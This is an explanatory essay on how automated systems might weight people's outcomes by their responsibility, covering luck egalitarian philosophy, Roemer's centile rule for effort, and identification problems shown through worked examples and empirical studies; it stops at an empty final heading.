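# Measuring effort and circumstance when automated systems weight people's outcomes by responsibility

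## What does it mean to weight outcomes by responsibility?

Responsibility weighting means giving a person's gain or loss more or less weight in a decision depending on how responsible the decision-maker holds them for their situation. A hospital does this if it puts a non-smoker ahead of a smoker for the same lung treatment because the smoker helped cause his own illness. A benefits office does it if it pays less to someone who quit a job than to someone who lost one. The philosophical case for the practice comes mostly from luck egalitarianism, a family of theories of distributive justice. Its central claim is that a person suffers an injustice if they are worse off because of something they neither chose nor were at fault for (Brouwer and Kloeg, *Luck egalitarianism*, 2025).

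Algorithms already inform decisions about credit, bail, medical care and public services, according to *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019). The Computing Community Consortium (CCC), an American research body, produced the report from a workshop it held for computer scientists, economists and legal experts. An automated system that weighted outcomes by responsibility would need a number for each person's responsibility, whereas a human official can act on a rough sense of whether someone is to blame.

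### The luck egalitarian idea

John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that the natural lottery of talent is morally arbitrary and that inequalities should work to the benefit of the worst off. Critics often complained that his theory requires transfers to people who are poor because they are lazy. Ronald Dworkin's two 1981 essays, both titled "What is Equality?", gave egalitarians an answer. Dworkin separated option luck, the outcome of deliberate gambles, from brute luck, the outcome of risks nobody chose to run. Knight's survey *Luck Egalitarianism* (2013) repeats his examples. Shares that rise after you buy them are good option luck, and a meteorite that hits you is bad brute luck. Dworkin would compensate the meteorite's victim, but he would tell the losing investor that the loss "was the fair price of the possibility of gain".

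Two papers from 1989 gave choice a more central role. In *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, Arneson (1989) imagined two people with the same tastes, abilities and resources who gamble for high stakes, leaving one rich and the other poor. He thought it inappropriate to insist afterwards that their welfare be equal. On his account, justice requires that people face equally good arrays of options and be equally able to use them, but it permits later inequalities that come from voluntary choice or negligence. In *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, Cohen (1989) wanted to eliminate "involuntary disadvantage", meaning disadvantage that does not appropriately reflect the sufferer's choices.

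These writers disagree about what to equalise (resources, opportunity for welfare, or a broader "advantage") and about where responsibility begins. Suppose a man likes only plovers' eggs because his family ate them when he was a child. Dworkin would leave him to pay for the taste because it is part of his own preferences, but Cohen would not, because the man never chose it. So two luck egalitarians who know everything about him can still disagree about whether he should pay.

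Many philosophers reject the view. On the right, Robert Nozick held that the justice of a distribution depends on whether it came about without robbery, extortion and the like. Elizabeth Anderson, an egalitarian, coined the term "luck egalitarianism" in a 1999 critique, though Dworkin himself disavowed the label. In Anderson's best-known case, an uninsured driver causes a crash, and the ambulance crew leaves him to die by the road when they learn he was at fault. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Is Good Luck Unfair?*, Samuel Scheffler contends that the view misconstrues the ideal of equality. Other critics object that a state shows people disrespect when it judges their choices.

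### The objective

Dworkin, Arneson and Cohen stated principles about inequality, and a machine needs something it can compute. The simplest translation is to choose the option with the largest value of

Σ w(r) × u

where the sum runs over the people affected. For each person, u is the gain or loss that the option would bring. The number r, between 0 and 1, is the estimate of how far that person is responsible for the bad situation they are in, and w is the rule that turns the estimate into a weight. For people in need, w falls as r rises. If w is the same for everybody, the formula is an ordinary sum of gains.

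Cohen's view supports a sliding weight rather than a yes-or-no test. He wrote that the genuineness of a choice is a matter of degree, and that egalitarians should redress a disadvantage to the extent that it does not reflect genuine choice. A sliding weight requires more information than an ordinary sum, which needs only the gains and losses. In *Equality of opportunity*, a survey of the economics that grew out of this philosophy, Roemer and Trannoy (2013) point out that anyone who ranks policies by equality of opportunity must also know how far individuals are responsible for their outcomes, and welfare data alone cannot supply this.

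The translation is imperfect because a weighted sum ignores how badly off people are to begin with, which egalitarians care about a good deal. Arneson later favoured a hybrid, "responsibility-catering prioritarianism", in which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is and the less responsible the recipient is for being badly off. In the example below, the two patients are equally sick, which avoids this complication.

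Ana and Ben have the same lung disease at the same stage, but there is only one course of a drug to treat it. Ana has never smoked, while Ben smoked for thirty years. The drug suits Ben's case slightly better, so it would give him ten more years of life and Ana eight. Suppose the rule weights each patient's outcome by w(r) = 1 − 0.5r, where r is the patient's responsibility for being ill. A fully responsible patient (r = 1) gets half the normal weight, and Ana's r is zero.

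| Estimate of Ben's r | Ben's weight | Ben's weighted gain | Ana's weighted gain | Who gets the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not used (equal weights) | 1.00 | 10.0 | 8.0 | Ben |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 8.5 | 8.0 | Ben |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 7.0 | 8.0 | Ana |

The medical facts are the same in every row. The decision depends on whether the estimate of Ben's responsibility is above or below 0.4, the point at which his weighted gain equals Ana's. If the drug would help both patients equally, that threshold drops to zero, and any positive estimate for Ben, however small or uncertain, means Ana gets the drug. Estimates of r therefore matter most when the patients would benefit by similar amounts.

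They also matter more when w is steep. If a fully responsible patient lost only a tenth of the normal weight, Ben would get the drug whatever his r. How steep to make w is a moral question. Luck egalitarians call an answer to it a "principle of stakes", an account of which consequences of a choice the chooser should bear. One such principle has people bear every consequence of their option luck. In the formula that is roughly a weight of zero at r = 1, and it leads to the outcome in Anderson's example of the driver at the roadside. Others have people bear only the consequences they deserve to bear, or only those it would be best for society that they bear. Brouwer and Kloeg test these principles on Agnes, who is hurt while rescuing a neighbour from a burning house. She knowingly chose the risk, so a weight that depended only on how voluntary the choice was would move her down the queue, which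 hardly anyone would want.

### What the estimate is an estimate of

Suppose the moral question is settled and w is fixed. The system still has to find r for Ben, which requires more information than his thirty years of smoking.

A *circumstance* is a factor that affects a person's outcome but for which nobody holds them responsible. For smoking, the economist John Roemer suggested in Boston Review that circumstances might include a person's economic class, ethnicity, level of education, and whether their parents smoked. He left the list for society to choose and expected it to grow. After it emerged that cigarette makers had long known nicotine was addictive, he added a biological disposition to addiction, if medicine could ever measure it. Smoking that had seemed a matter of personal responsibility would then count as partly a matter of circumstance, even though smokers' behavior had not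 changed. A *type* is the group of people who share the same listed circumstances, such as sixty-year-old Black male steelworkers. Roemer's measure of responsibility compares a person only with others of the same type.

*Exertion* is what a person actually did, whatever caused them to do it. For Ben it is the number of years and packs, and for a student it is hours of study. *Responsible effort* is the part of exertion or choice that society holds the person responsible for, which may be much less than the whole. Teaching material from Stanford University on equality of opportunity gives the example of children who would rather play than work at school. They do not seem responsible for that choice, at least up to a certain age. A teacher could record how little they work, but the record would not show how much of that they should answer for.

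Rawls thought that adults raise the same difficulty. People with greater natural gifts and better alternatives are more likely to strive conscientiously, he wrote, and there seems to be "no way to discount for their greater good fortune". Cohen takes this as a practical objection. On his reading, Rawls allows that some striving may be admirable but ignores effort altogether because no one can tell how much of it is. Cohen replied that not knowing how much effort merits reward hardly justifies rewarding it at 0 percent when a rate between 0 and 100 is available, for example through the tax system. He also argued that Rawls was inconsistent, since Rawls made people bear the full cost of expensive tastes that, by Rawls's own account, they had only "some part" in forming.

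*Luck*, in the theory's name and as Cohen and others use it, covers everything unchosen, including parentage. For measurement, it helps to limit the word to chance events that affect an outcome and are neither effort nor a listed circumstance. Suppose two men smoke the same cigarettes for thirty years, and one of them falls ill. Dworkin cited sick smokers as people who may have taken a gamble and lost. Fleurbaey (2007), in *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets*, argues that nobody should be held responsible for losing, because nobody controls how a gamble comes out, and few people like to lose even if some like to gamble. He describes a proposal by Julian Le Grand that would bring unlucky smokers up to the average well-being of all smokers, with the lucky ones paying for it through taxes. On that approach, Ben is responsible for running the risk but not for falling ill, so his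 r for the illness should be lower than his r for the smoking.

Causation complicates this further. Suppose Ben also worked with asbestos and would have developed the same disease had he never smoked. Luck egalitarians who tie responsibility to choice would still charge him because he chose to smoke, while those who tie it to control would not, because he would have developed the disease anyway. Brouwer and Kloeg make the same point with a reckless motorcyclist whose accident would have happened however he rode. To apply the control view, a system would need to know whether Ben would have developed the disease if he had never smoked.

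If hard determinism is true and nobody is ever responsible for anything, then r is zero for everyone, all the weights are equal and the formula reduces to the ordinary sum. Arneson accepted that his own theory would likewise reduce to plain equality of welfare. Cohen conceded that egalitarians may be unable to avoid the free will problem and called that "just tough luck". He also made a remark more useful to anyone designing a measure, that the more a person knew when choosing, the less cause for complaint they have afterwards. This suggests looking for evidence of what people knew when they chose. For example, someone who took up smoking after years of public warnings has a weaker complaint than someone who started before them.

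### Why "effort" covers more than hard work

In this literature, "effort" often means much more than diligence. The CCC report defines "effort variables" as factors for which individuals are assumed to be responsible, and hard work is only one of those. Arneson's examples of choices people should answer for include the gamblers, a person who gives up personal welfare to save the whales, and a person who deliberately cultivates an expensive taste. Arneson adds that none of them need be at fault. Cohen's example is a man who buys his groceries at Fortnum's, the luxury London shop, because he cannot be bothered to walk to the street market. Dworkin wanted shares to be "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive", and a book review, *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000), lists the choices this covers: investing or consuming, living cheaply or expensively, and doing more or less profitable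 work. In Roemer's smoking example, effort amounts to not smoking.

The wide meaning of effort comes from how economists divide the causes of an outcome. They list circumstances and assign whatever is left to effort. Roemer says that once society has sorted people into types, a person's place within their type is by definition the result of autonomous choice, because society has already taken out everything it regards as beyond their control. This definition is convenient, but it counts any circumstance that nobody thought to list as effort, and luck too unless the analyst removes it separately. A study's figure for "effort" may therefore reflect very little of how hard people tried.

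### Judging a population and judging a person

One question is how much effort matters across a population. Roemer and Trannoy describe a fast-growing empirical literature that estimates how unequal opportunities are in different countries, meaning how much of the inequality in income or another outcome is associated with circumstances. Another question is how far Ben is responsible for his illness. The two questions sound alike, and an answer to the first can look like a rough answer to the second.

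The drug example shows why a group's average responsibility can be wrong for individual members. Suppose researchers somehow established that smokers like Ben are, on average, 0.6 responsible for their condition. That average would be correct if half of them were 0.3 responsible and half were 0.9. A hospital that entered 0.6 for every smoker would give the drug to Ana over any of them, even though its own rule would give it to the smokers at 0.3. Half of its decisions would be wrong, and the hospital could not tell from the average which half.

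Real population studies are even further from measuring r, because they usually report a share of inequality rather than an average degree of responsibility. If circumstances account for 40 percent of the differences in how long people smoke, that figure describes how people differ from one another, so we can't use it to divide Ben's thirty years of smoking into twelve that his background caused and eighteen that he chose.

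For some purposes the population answer is enough. A government can use it to decide whether to spend more on schools for children from poor families. The tax that Cohen suggested in reply to Rawls could also rest on a general view of how much effort merits reward, because a tax schedule treats everyone with the same earnings alike, and no one has to find out why any of them worked hard. The weighted sum, however, contains a separate r for each person, and in Ben's case an error of a few tenths is enough to change who gets the drug.

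## Can observable data separate effort from circumstance?

The hospital in the drug example could look up how long Ben smoked, but no medical record contains r, his degree of responsibility. An analyst would have to infer it from a model of how effort and circumstance produce an outcome. Two equations are enough to show the difficulty:

y = f(c, e, luck)

e = g(c, v)

Here y is an outcome such as an exam mark, c is a person's circumstances and e is their effort. Effort depends partly on circumstances and partly on v, what the person contributes. Economists call effort endogenous when circumstances partly cause it. Roemer and Trannoy describe how researchers with rich data estimate these relationships. They fit one equation for the outcome and another for each kind of effort, with circumstances as a cause in all of them.

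Even a perfect record of y, c and e would not include v, so anyone who wants to hold people responsible only for what their circumstances did not cause has to infer v from the other three.

### Six students

Suppose six university students keep exact records of how many hours they study each week. Ada, Alan and Amy come from advantaged homes and study 20, 30 and 40 hours. Dan, Dora and Dev come from disadvantaged homes and study 5, 15 and 25. The advantaged students average 30 hours and the disadvantaged students 15, a gap of 15 hours.

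Background may cause the whole gap. Advantaged students may have a quiet room and no need for a paid job, which would add 15 hours to what they would otherwise do. Or background may have no effect, and these particular advantaged students may contribute more. The table gives each student's v under both explanations.

| Student | Background | Hours recorded | v if advantage adds 15 hours | v if advantage adds nothing |
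|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | advantaged | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Alan | advantaged | 30 | 15 | 30 |
| Amy | advantaged | 40 | 25 | 40 |
| Dan | disadvantaged | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Dora | disadvantaged | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Dev | disadvantaged | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Both accounts fit the records exactly, and so does any account in between. If advantage adds b hours, Alan's v is 30 − b and Dev's is 25, so Dev has contributed more than Alan whenever b is above 5.

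Suppose Alan and Dev both fail an exam, and the college has one place with a tutor who would help either of them equally. A college that weighted their gains by responsibility would favour whichever had contributed more, because he is less to blame for failing. That would be Dev if b is 15 and Alan if b is 0.

With six million students in the same pattern, the analyst would know the 15-hour gap very precisely but still would not know b. This is a failure of identification, which means that more than one value of b fits the data and the assumptions, however many students are included. The analyst can get a single value only by making a further assumption.

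### Roemer's centile rule

The best-known way of comparing effort across backgrounds adds such an assumption. Roemer (2024), in *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*, sets out the method, which works like this:

1. Choose an outcome, such as income, and list the circumstances that affect it.
2. Sort people into types, so that everyone in a type has roughly the same circumstances.
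3. Within each type, line people up from least exertion to most.
4. Treat the overall pattern of exertion in a type as one more circumstance. Nobody in a type that studies little on average is responsible for that average.
5. Find each person's centile within their own type. That centile is the person's degree of effort, and people at the same centile of different types count as having tried equally hard.

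Roemer gives the example of Jack, a white man from an advantaged background, and Jill, a black woman from a disadvantaged one. Each has an income at the 60th centile of their own type. He concludes that they have made the same degree of effort, even though Jack may have studied for many more hours.

Among the six students, Amy and Dev are at the top of their types, Alan and Dora in the middle, and Ada and Dan at the bottom. The rule therefore ranks Dev's 25 hours above Alan's 30 and treats Dan's 5 hours as equal to Ada's 20. These rankings match the table's column for an advantage of 15 hours, where v takes the same values (5, 15 and 25) in both backgrounds.

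The rule uses only ranks, so it ignores the size of the gaps between students' hours. If Dev cut his studying to 16 hours, he would still be top of his type and come out ahead of Alan. His rank also depends on who else is in the type. If two more students from disadvantaged homes enrolled and studied 30 hours each, Dev would drop to the middle of his type, level with Alan, without changing anything he does. These problems matter little when comparing the whole income distributions of two types, which is Roemer's main purpose, but they matter a good deal to Dev if the college uses his centile to decide about the tutor.

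### What has to be true for the rule to work

The centile measures effort only if the list of circumstances is complete, effort has one dimension, and the outcome rises with effort and does not depend on luck.

Suppose Dan spends his evenings looking after his sick father, and the analyst has not listed caring as a circumstance. The rule puts Dan at the bottom of his type. If the analyst then adds caring to the list, Dan joins a type of disadvantaged carers who study, say, one, two and five hours a week, and he moves to the top even though he studies no more than before.

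Roemer accepts that this happens and recommends including as many circumstances as the data allow, but each added circumstance divides the population into smaller types. In his example, five circumstances (family income, sex, race, rural or urban background, and IQ) divide a population of about a million into 128 types of about 8,000 people each, enough for meaningful centiles. Ten more yes-or-no circumstances would give 131,072 types of about eight people each. Roemer also holds that everything that happened to a person before an age of consent, perhaps 16, should count as circumstance. Hardly any two people share a biography, so a complete list by this standard would put nearly everyone in a type of their own, with nobody to rank them against.

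Statistical checks can sometimes show that the data leave out a relevant factor. If the unexplained part of the students' marks correlates with the unexplained part of their study hours, an unrecorded factor such as innate talent may be affecting both. But as Roemer and Trannoy point out, the analyst can't tell from this whether the missing factor counts as circumstance or effort.

The assumption that outcomes rise with effort is needed when nobody has recorded effort, which is the usual case. A college without exact study records would rank students by their marks, and this gives the same order as ranking them by effort only if more effort always earns a higher mark. Roemer sets aside what he calls useless effort, where someone works hard on a mistaken idea of what will help. If Amy spends her 40 hours copying out the textbook, while Alan spends his 30 on practice problems and gets the better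 mark, the college would rank Alan's effort above Amy's.

Studying also takes several forms, and a single ranking of effort has to combine them. Roemer and Trannoy suggest using regression, a statistical method, to estimate how much each form adds to the outcome. Suppose Ada attends 10 classes a week and studies for another 20 hours, while Alan attends 4 classes and studies for another 30 hours. If each class adds two marks and each hour of study adds one, Ada's total is 40 and Alan's is 38. If a new lecturer is worse and each class adds only one mark, Ada's total falls to 30 and Alan's to 34. Alan now counts as the harder worker, although neither student has changed what they do. The ranking changes because regression weights measure how much an activity adds to the outcome, not how hard it is to do.

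*Equality of opportunity and luck* (Lefranc, Pistolesi and Trannoy, 2009) treats luck as a third factor beside circumstances and effort. One of its examples is the Vietnam draft lottery, which could send one of two similar men into the army and leave him worse off for years. An analyst who recognises only circumstances and effort, and does not list the draft number as a circumstance, will count the difference between the two men as effort. Roemer has conceded that this happens in his model, and the only remedy he proposes for such chance events is to measure more circumstances.

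Lefranc and colleagues show that once luck is present, a person's rank reflects luck and effort together. They construct an example with two types in which effort is either low or high and luck decides between two equally likely outcomes:

| | Outcome with low effort | Outcome with high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Type A | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 |
| Type B | 1 or 3 | 2 or 4 |

In both types the outcomes 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equally common. The example shows that types can have identical outcome distributions without having equal opportunities. It also raises a problem for the centile rule, which assigns the same degree of effort to everyone with an outcome of 3 because they have the same rank in either type. Yet in type A only someone who made a high effort gets a 3, and in type B only someone who made a low effort and was lucky does. An analyst who could observe effort could work out luck as the remainder,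 but one who sees only outcomes and circumstances cannot separate effort from luck.

### Does the rule discover responsible effort or define it?

Suppose the list of circumstances is complete, the study records are exact, and luck has no influence. Suppose also that background adds nothing to study time, so that Alan's v is 30 and Dev's is 25. The rule still places Dev above Alan, because it always attributes the difference between types to circumstance, whatever actually caused it. Since no study records could count against that attribution, it is an assumption built into the rule rather than a finding from the records.

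Roemer defends measuring effort by people's rank within their type with a thought experiment. If we could separate people from their circumstances, he argues, the propensity to make an effort would have the same distribution in every type. Lefranc and colleagues call this the relativist view of effort. They contrast it with an absolutist view, on which 30 hours of study is more effort than 25, whoever does it, and they say that the choice between the two "is not an empirical matter". *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018), which restates Roemer's theory for machine learning, adopts his convention unchanged. It treats two people as having made the same effort if they have the same rank in their types, and calls a policy fair if people at the same rank have the same distribution of outcomes whatever their circumstances.

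Roemer correctly argues that the pattern of effort in a type is not any individual's doing. In a group of 8,000 people, no one is responsible for the average. But individuals can still be responsible for their own contributions to it. If each advantaged student really had put in 15 extra hours of their own accord, each would be responsible for those hours.

A better defence starts from the fact that people don't choose the type they are born into. If children of rich and poor parents differ systematically in v, the difference must come from being born rich or poor, or from something that goes with it, so it looks like one more circumstance. This is persuasive for parental income or race, but much less so for circumstances that people partly bring about, such as education or occupation in Roemer's own smoking example. Hard-working people may be more likely to finish a degree, and a rule that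 compares graduates only with other graduates then takes away credit for some of the work they did to get it.

So the rule defines degrees of effort, and the definition is more reasonable for some lists of circumstances than for others. Roemer says it is sensible to treat Jack and Jill as equal only if we have a causal theory of why Jill's circumstances made it harder for her to study. He does not think more detailed measurement can replace such a theory. When a collaborator proposed using brain scans as circumstances in a study of several countries, Roemer objected strongly. He argued that every action has some corresponding brain state, so we learn nothing about whether a person is responsible for an action by finding that state.

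### What an experiment could add

An experiment might supply the causal evidence. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) describes three levels of causal question, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged as a ladder. The lowest rung is association, which comes from observing the world as it is. The middle rung is intervention, which involves changing something, and the top rung is counterfactuals, which concern what might have been. The six study records are on the lowest rung, and a randomised experiment is on the middle one.

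In the best possible experiment, researchers would give advantaged circumstances to a random half of a large group of students like Dan, Dora and Dev. If equal numbers of the other half studied 5, 15 and 25 hours, and equal numbers of the advantaged half studied 20, 30 and 40, the researchers could conclude that advantage raises study time by 15 hours on average, because chance decided who was in each group. That would rule out the account on which background has no effect.

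It does not tell the college what Dev would have done. The amount a particular person would have exerted in other circumstances is their counterfactual effort, and the experiment is compatible with very different values of it:

| Student | Hours without advantages | Hours with advantages, if ranks stay the same | Hours with advantages, if ranks reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | 5 | 20 | 40 |
| Dora | 15 | 30 | 30 |
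| Dev | 25 | 40 | 20 |
| Average | 15 | 30 | 30 |

If ranks stay the same, every student gains 15 hours. If they reverse, Dan gains 35, Dora gains 15 and Dev loses 5, which is still an average gain of 15. A reversal is plausible. Dev may study because a degree is his only way out of poverty, and he might study less if his family had money. Dan may be a keen student whose night job limits his study time.

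There are six ways to match the three results with advantages to the three students, and the average effect is 15 in all of them. Dev's counterfactual effort is 20 hours in two of them, 30 in two and 40 in two. The researchers could not identify the correct match by running a larger experiment, because they can observe each student's hours in only one group. To settle on one figure for Dev, they have to assume that people keep their rank when their circumstances change.

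Who gets the tutor's place depends on that assumption about ranks. Alan, who has the advantages, studies 30 hours. If ranks stay the same, Dev would study 40 hours with those advantages, so he tries harder than Alan. If ranks reverse, Dev would study 20 hours, so Alan tries harder.

Actual experiments fall well short of this one. Researchers can randomise tutoring or cash grants, but not parents. Roemer and Trannoy observe that experiments usually address much narrower problems than the ones in this field, where the aim is to explain how someone arrives at an income or a state of health over much of a lifetime. They think a full causal understanding of that process is out of reach at present. (Without one, the links that population studies report between background and outcomes can also mislead, a problem for later.)

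### Following one person over time

If comparing different people cannot show what Dev would do, the college might observe Dev for longer. Repeated observation helps most with luck. Suppose the choice of exam questions typically moves his mark up or down by about 8 points. The average of 16 tests would then typically be off by only about 2 points, if luck on each test is independent. Roemer and Trannoy prefer lifetime hours of work to a single year's hours for a similar reason. Someone can make up hours lost in a bad year, so the lifetime total is closer to what the person chose.

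Luck does not always even out over a lifetime. Lefranc and colleagues give the example of a generation of farmers who suffer bad weather early in their careers, have to sell their land to the banks, and spend the rest of their lives as tenants. Thirty years of records for one of these farmers would contain thirty low incomes, all partly due to the same few bad harvests. A student who fails an early exam through illness and loses a scholarship may be in the same position.

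Averaging also doesn't remove the effect of constant circumstances. Dev's average over three years contains both his v and the effect of his background, because both were present every week. To separate them, the college would need to see his background change. Suppose his family comes into money in his second year and his studying rises from 25 hours to 40. That rise looks like a direct measurement of how much his circumstances had reduced his studying, and it is the closest thing to a counterfactual that anyone can observe.

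To read it that way, the college has to assume that Dev's own contribution stayed the same between the two years, that nothing else relevant changed, such as how close finals were, and that the years without money had no lasting effect on his habits or expectations. The last assumption is the hardest to believe, because the college mainly wants to measure the effect of growing up poor. Some circumstances, such as who a person's parents are, never change.

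### The circus child

Some researchers think effort and circumstance cannot be separated, even in principle. Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, give the example of a child born into a circus family, which is a circumstance. The child has a talent for acrobatics and chooses to practise, which is effort. The parents notice the talent and begin to nurture it, which is lucky for the child, who responds by practising harder. They say the child's success as an acrobat is due to both the family and the child's own work, and conclude that responsible effort and arbitrary circumstances are "impossible to disentangle".

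Part of the trouble is arithmetical. Suppose a child's skill equals hours of practice multiplied by the quality of coaching, and the child has 10 hours of practice and coaching of quality 3, for a skill of 30. If either number were zero, the skill would be zero. All 30 points depend on both factors, so even someone who knows the formula and both numbers cannot divide the 30 into a part due to practice and a part due to coaching without some further convention.

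That is a strong objection to splitting an outcome into shares, but a responsibility weight need not depend on such a split. The college could instead ask how much this child would have practised in a family of accountants. That question may well have an answer, even though nobody can observe it. The circus example therefore does not show that v does not exist, only that we lack the evidence to measure it.

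The order of events in the example creates a more practical problem. The parents' coaching is a circumstance, but it is partly a response to the child's early practice, so an analyst can't isolate what the child did by either listing coaching as a circumstance or leaving it out. If the analyst lists it, the rule compares the child with other well-coached children, many of whom also earned their coaching by practising, and the child looks ordinary. If the analyst leaves it out, the parents' help counts as the child's effort.

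Arif Khan and colleagues like Roemer's rule because, as they read it, he doesn't split a person's qualifications into effort and circumstance and only compares people with others like them. They think the drawback is an "apples and oranges" problem, where people can use the rule to identify the best apple and the best orange but not to choose between them. Roemer would not quite agree, since he does compare Jack with Jill and judges them equal, but that doesn't help someone who has only one place to fill. If Amy and Dev were the candidates for the tutor, they would tie under the rule, with one at 40 hours and the other at 25.

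They also object that employers need people who are qualified, not people who would have been qualified in other circumstances. This objection matters in hiring, but it has less force when a hospital or college is deciding whom to help, because there the purpose of the estimate is to judge how the person came to need help.

### Is "approximately right" good enough for one person?

Roemer writes that philosophers enjoy inventing cases where an analyst using his method blames lack of effort for something caused by a circumstance left out of the model. His general reply is that this holds social science to the standard of an ideal theory. He argues that social scientists and policy makers care about statistical outcomes, that every model simplifies, and that "we want to get things approximately right".

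For many policies this is a good reply. In one of his examples, a health ministry wants to narrow the gap in life expectancy between rich and poor, and must decide how much to spend on each case of cancer and of tuberculosis, which only the poor catch. Roemer and Trannoy work through a version in which the answer is $686 per case of cancer and $13,027 per case of tuberculosis. To calculate those figures, the ministry needs to know how lifestyles and disease vary within each type, but not how any particular patient lived. The hospital treats everyone with the same disease alike. If the researchers have misjudged a few people's lifestyles, the two amounts hardly change.

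Averaging shrinks errors because they cancel. Suppose the method typically misplaces a person by 20 centiles, too high as often as too low, and independently from one person to the next. The error in the average for a type of 8,000 people is then about a fifth of a centile, but the typical error for Dev or Alan individually is still 20 centiles. Dev's true place is about 33 centiles above Alan's, so if the method puts Dev 20 too low and Alan 20 too high, Alan comes out ahead. Collecting data on more students would not reduce either error. Some errors don't cancel even in the average. Every student who is secretly looking after a parent gets a rank that is too low, and a larger sample doesn't correct this because it also contains more of these students.

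A college that estimates Dev's responsible effort will never see the true figure, so it cannot know how often it is wrong and has no grounds for saying that it is approximately right. Roemer could answer that institutions routinely make decisions about individuals from imperfect statistics. Doctors choose treatments based on average trial results, and insurers set premiums from other drivers' records. But an insurer can later compare its predictions with the accidents drivers actually had, then measure and correct its errors. Roemer himself remarks that social scientists can often observe whether their conclusions hold, while philosophers deal with claims that are not observable. A claim about how much of Dev's studying he is responsible for is also unobservable.

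His reply therefore supports policies that depend on the distributions of whole types, but not a formula with a separate r for each person.

Some recent work in welfare economics assigns weights directly to types. *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (2026) proposes evaluating income distributions with a parameter for how averse a planner is to inequality of opportunity. The higher the parameter, the faster the planner's concern shifts towards disadvantaged types, and each type's weight reflects that concern. To apply this to the tutor, the college would need to know only the students' backgrounds. Dev would come ahead of Alan because Dev belongs to the disadvantaged type, and the college would not have to estimate v for either of them. Dan and Dev would have equal weights, although Dev studies five times as long.

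## How strongly does background shape how hard people try?

In the example of the six students, how Dev compared with Alan depended on how many hours of study an advantaged home adds each week. Nobody has measured that number directly. But researchers can change one feature of people's situation at a time, such as the pay for a task, the manager on duty or a course at school, and compare what people do.

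Some of these studies recorded work itself, while others recorded a choice of school or a trait, such as patience, that probably affects how hard people work. A trait is weaker evidence of effort, because a patient child may still not study.

### Pay and supervision

People may try less because trying earns them less. In *Shallow Meritocracy*, Andre (2023) used a lottery to set workers' pay at either 50 cents or 10 cents a task, and those paid 50 cents completed about three times as many. Most real disadvantages don't appear as a stated pay rate, and their effect on effort is harder to see.

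Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017), in *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, looked for one such effect among 204 newly hired cashiers working 4,371 shifts in 34 stores of a French supermarket chain. French law forbids asking workers about their ethnicity, so the researchers identified minority cashiers by their North African or sub-Saharan African names. Each store had about five managers. A computer program set the rota without asking new cashiers for their preferences, so they could not choose whom they worked under.

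The managers took an implicit association test, which times how quickly a person sorts names and words. Someone who sorts faster when North African names go on the same side as words like "incompetent" scores as more biased. Biased managers might also be bad at their jobs, which would slow every cashier down, so the researchers compared how much minority cashiers' work changed from manager to manager with how much other cashiers' work did.

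When the manager was one standard deviation more biased, minority cashiers scanned 0.28 fewer items a minute, against an average of 18.5, and took about 1.2 seconds longer between customers. Their absence rate rose by 1 percentage point, a large increase for a workforce that misses only 1.6 percent of its shifts. These are probably underestimates, because scores on the bias test vary from one sitting to the next. Glover and colleagues calculate that the true effects could be about 1.8 times as large.

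With some assumptions, the researchers combined their measures into the number of customers a cashier serves in a day. By this measure, the average minority cashier ranked at the 53rd percentile of all cashiers, but at the 79th on days with unbiased managers. An employer who took output as a measure of effort would underrate her by 26 percentile points. Roemer's rule, which ranks people only within their type, would remove this penalty if all minority cashiers faced equally biased managers. Otherwise, a minority cashier with more biased managers would rank below an equally willing one elsewhere, unless the analyst had counted the managers' bias as a circumstance.

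Glover and colleagues conclude that biased managers probably had less to do with minority cashiers, who then made less effort. In the researchers' survey of former cashiers, minority cashiers were less likely to remember biased managers, and cashiers generally worked better under managers they remembered. Minority cashiers did not report that biased managers disliked them or gave them worse registers. Lower returns to effort would also be a natural explanation, since only 30 to 40 percent of these cashiers get a longer contract, partly on their managers' advice, and a cashier who expects a bad report has less reason to hurry. The survey suggests that limited contact with managers is the reason instead, but only half of the cashiers the researchers tried to contact answered it, so this explanation is less secure than the effect itself.

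Time at work also didn't measure effort alone. Minority cashiers spent less time at work under biased managers mainly because they stayed on after their shifts less often. Managers decide whom to ask to stay late, and biased managers may not have asked them. A system that treats hours worked as effort could therefore hold cashiers responsible for their managers' decisions.

The managers took the test an average of about 17 months after the shifts in the data, so their earlier experience with minority workers could have influenced their scores. The researchers think this is unlikely. They also found that the managers' age, gender and rank did not explain the results.

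### Expectations

At the end of middle school, pupils in Italy choose between academic, technical and vocational high schools, and any pupil may enrol in any of them. Boys without Italian citizenship choose vocational schools more often than Italian boys with the same test scores. In *Goals and Gaps*, Carlana, La Ferrara and Pinotti (2022) tested whether these boys would aim higher with encouragement. They randomly selected 70 of 145 middle schools in northern Italy and offered two years of career counselling and tutoring to the ten immigrant pupils with the best test scores in each. The study covered 1,217 pupils, including the corresponding pupils in the other 75 schools.

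In the schools without the programme, 67 percent of these boys chose an academic or technical school. The programme raised that share by 9 percentage points, to about the same level as Italian boys with the same initial scores. The boys' aspirations rose by 0.31 standard deviations and their test scores by 0.16. They also did as well in the first two years of high school as boys from schools without the programme, although more of them had chosen demanding courses. This suggests that they were able and willing to do the work.

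Counselling seems to have mattered more than tutoring. The programme gave extra tutoring to pupils who scored below 65 on the entry test. Pupils just below that mark attended 5.5 more sessions on average than pupils just above it, but they were no more likely to choose a demanding school.

Carlana and colleagues attribute about 3.6 points of the 9-point change in the boys' choices to higher aspirations and 3.3 to teachers, who became much more likely to recommend the demanding schools. This breakdown is less certain than the total because the researchers did not randomise aspirations and recommendations separately. If it is roughly right, more than a third of the change depended on teachers' advice, which a record of the boys' choices would not show.

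The experiment shows that modest encouragement can change a choice that might look like a lack of ambition. It did not measure hours of study or change anyone's background.

### Patience and persistence

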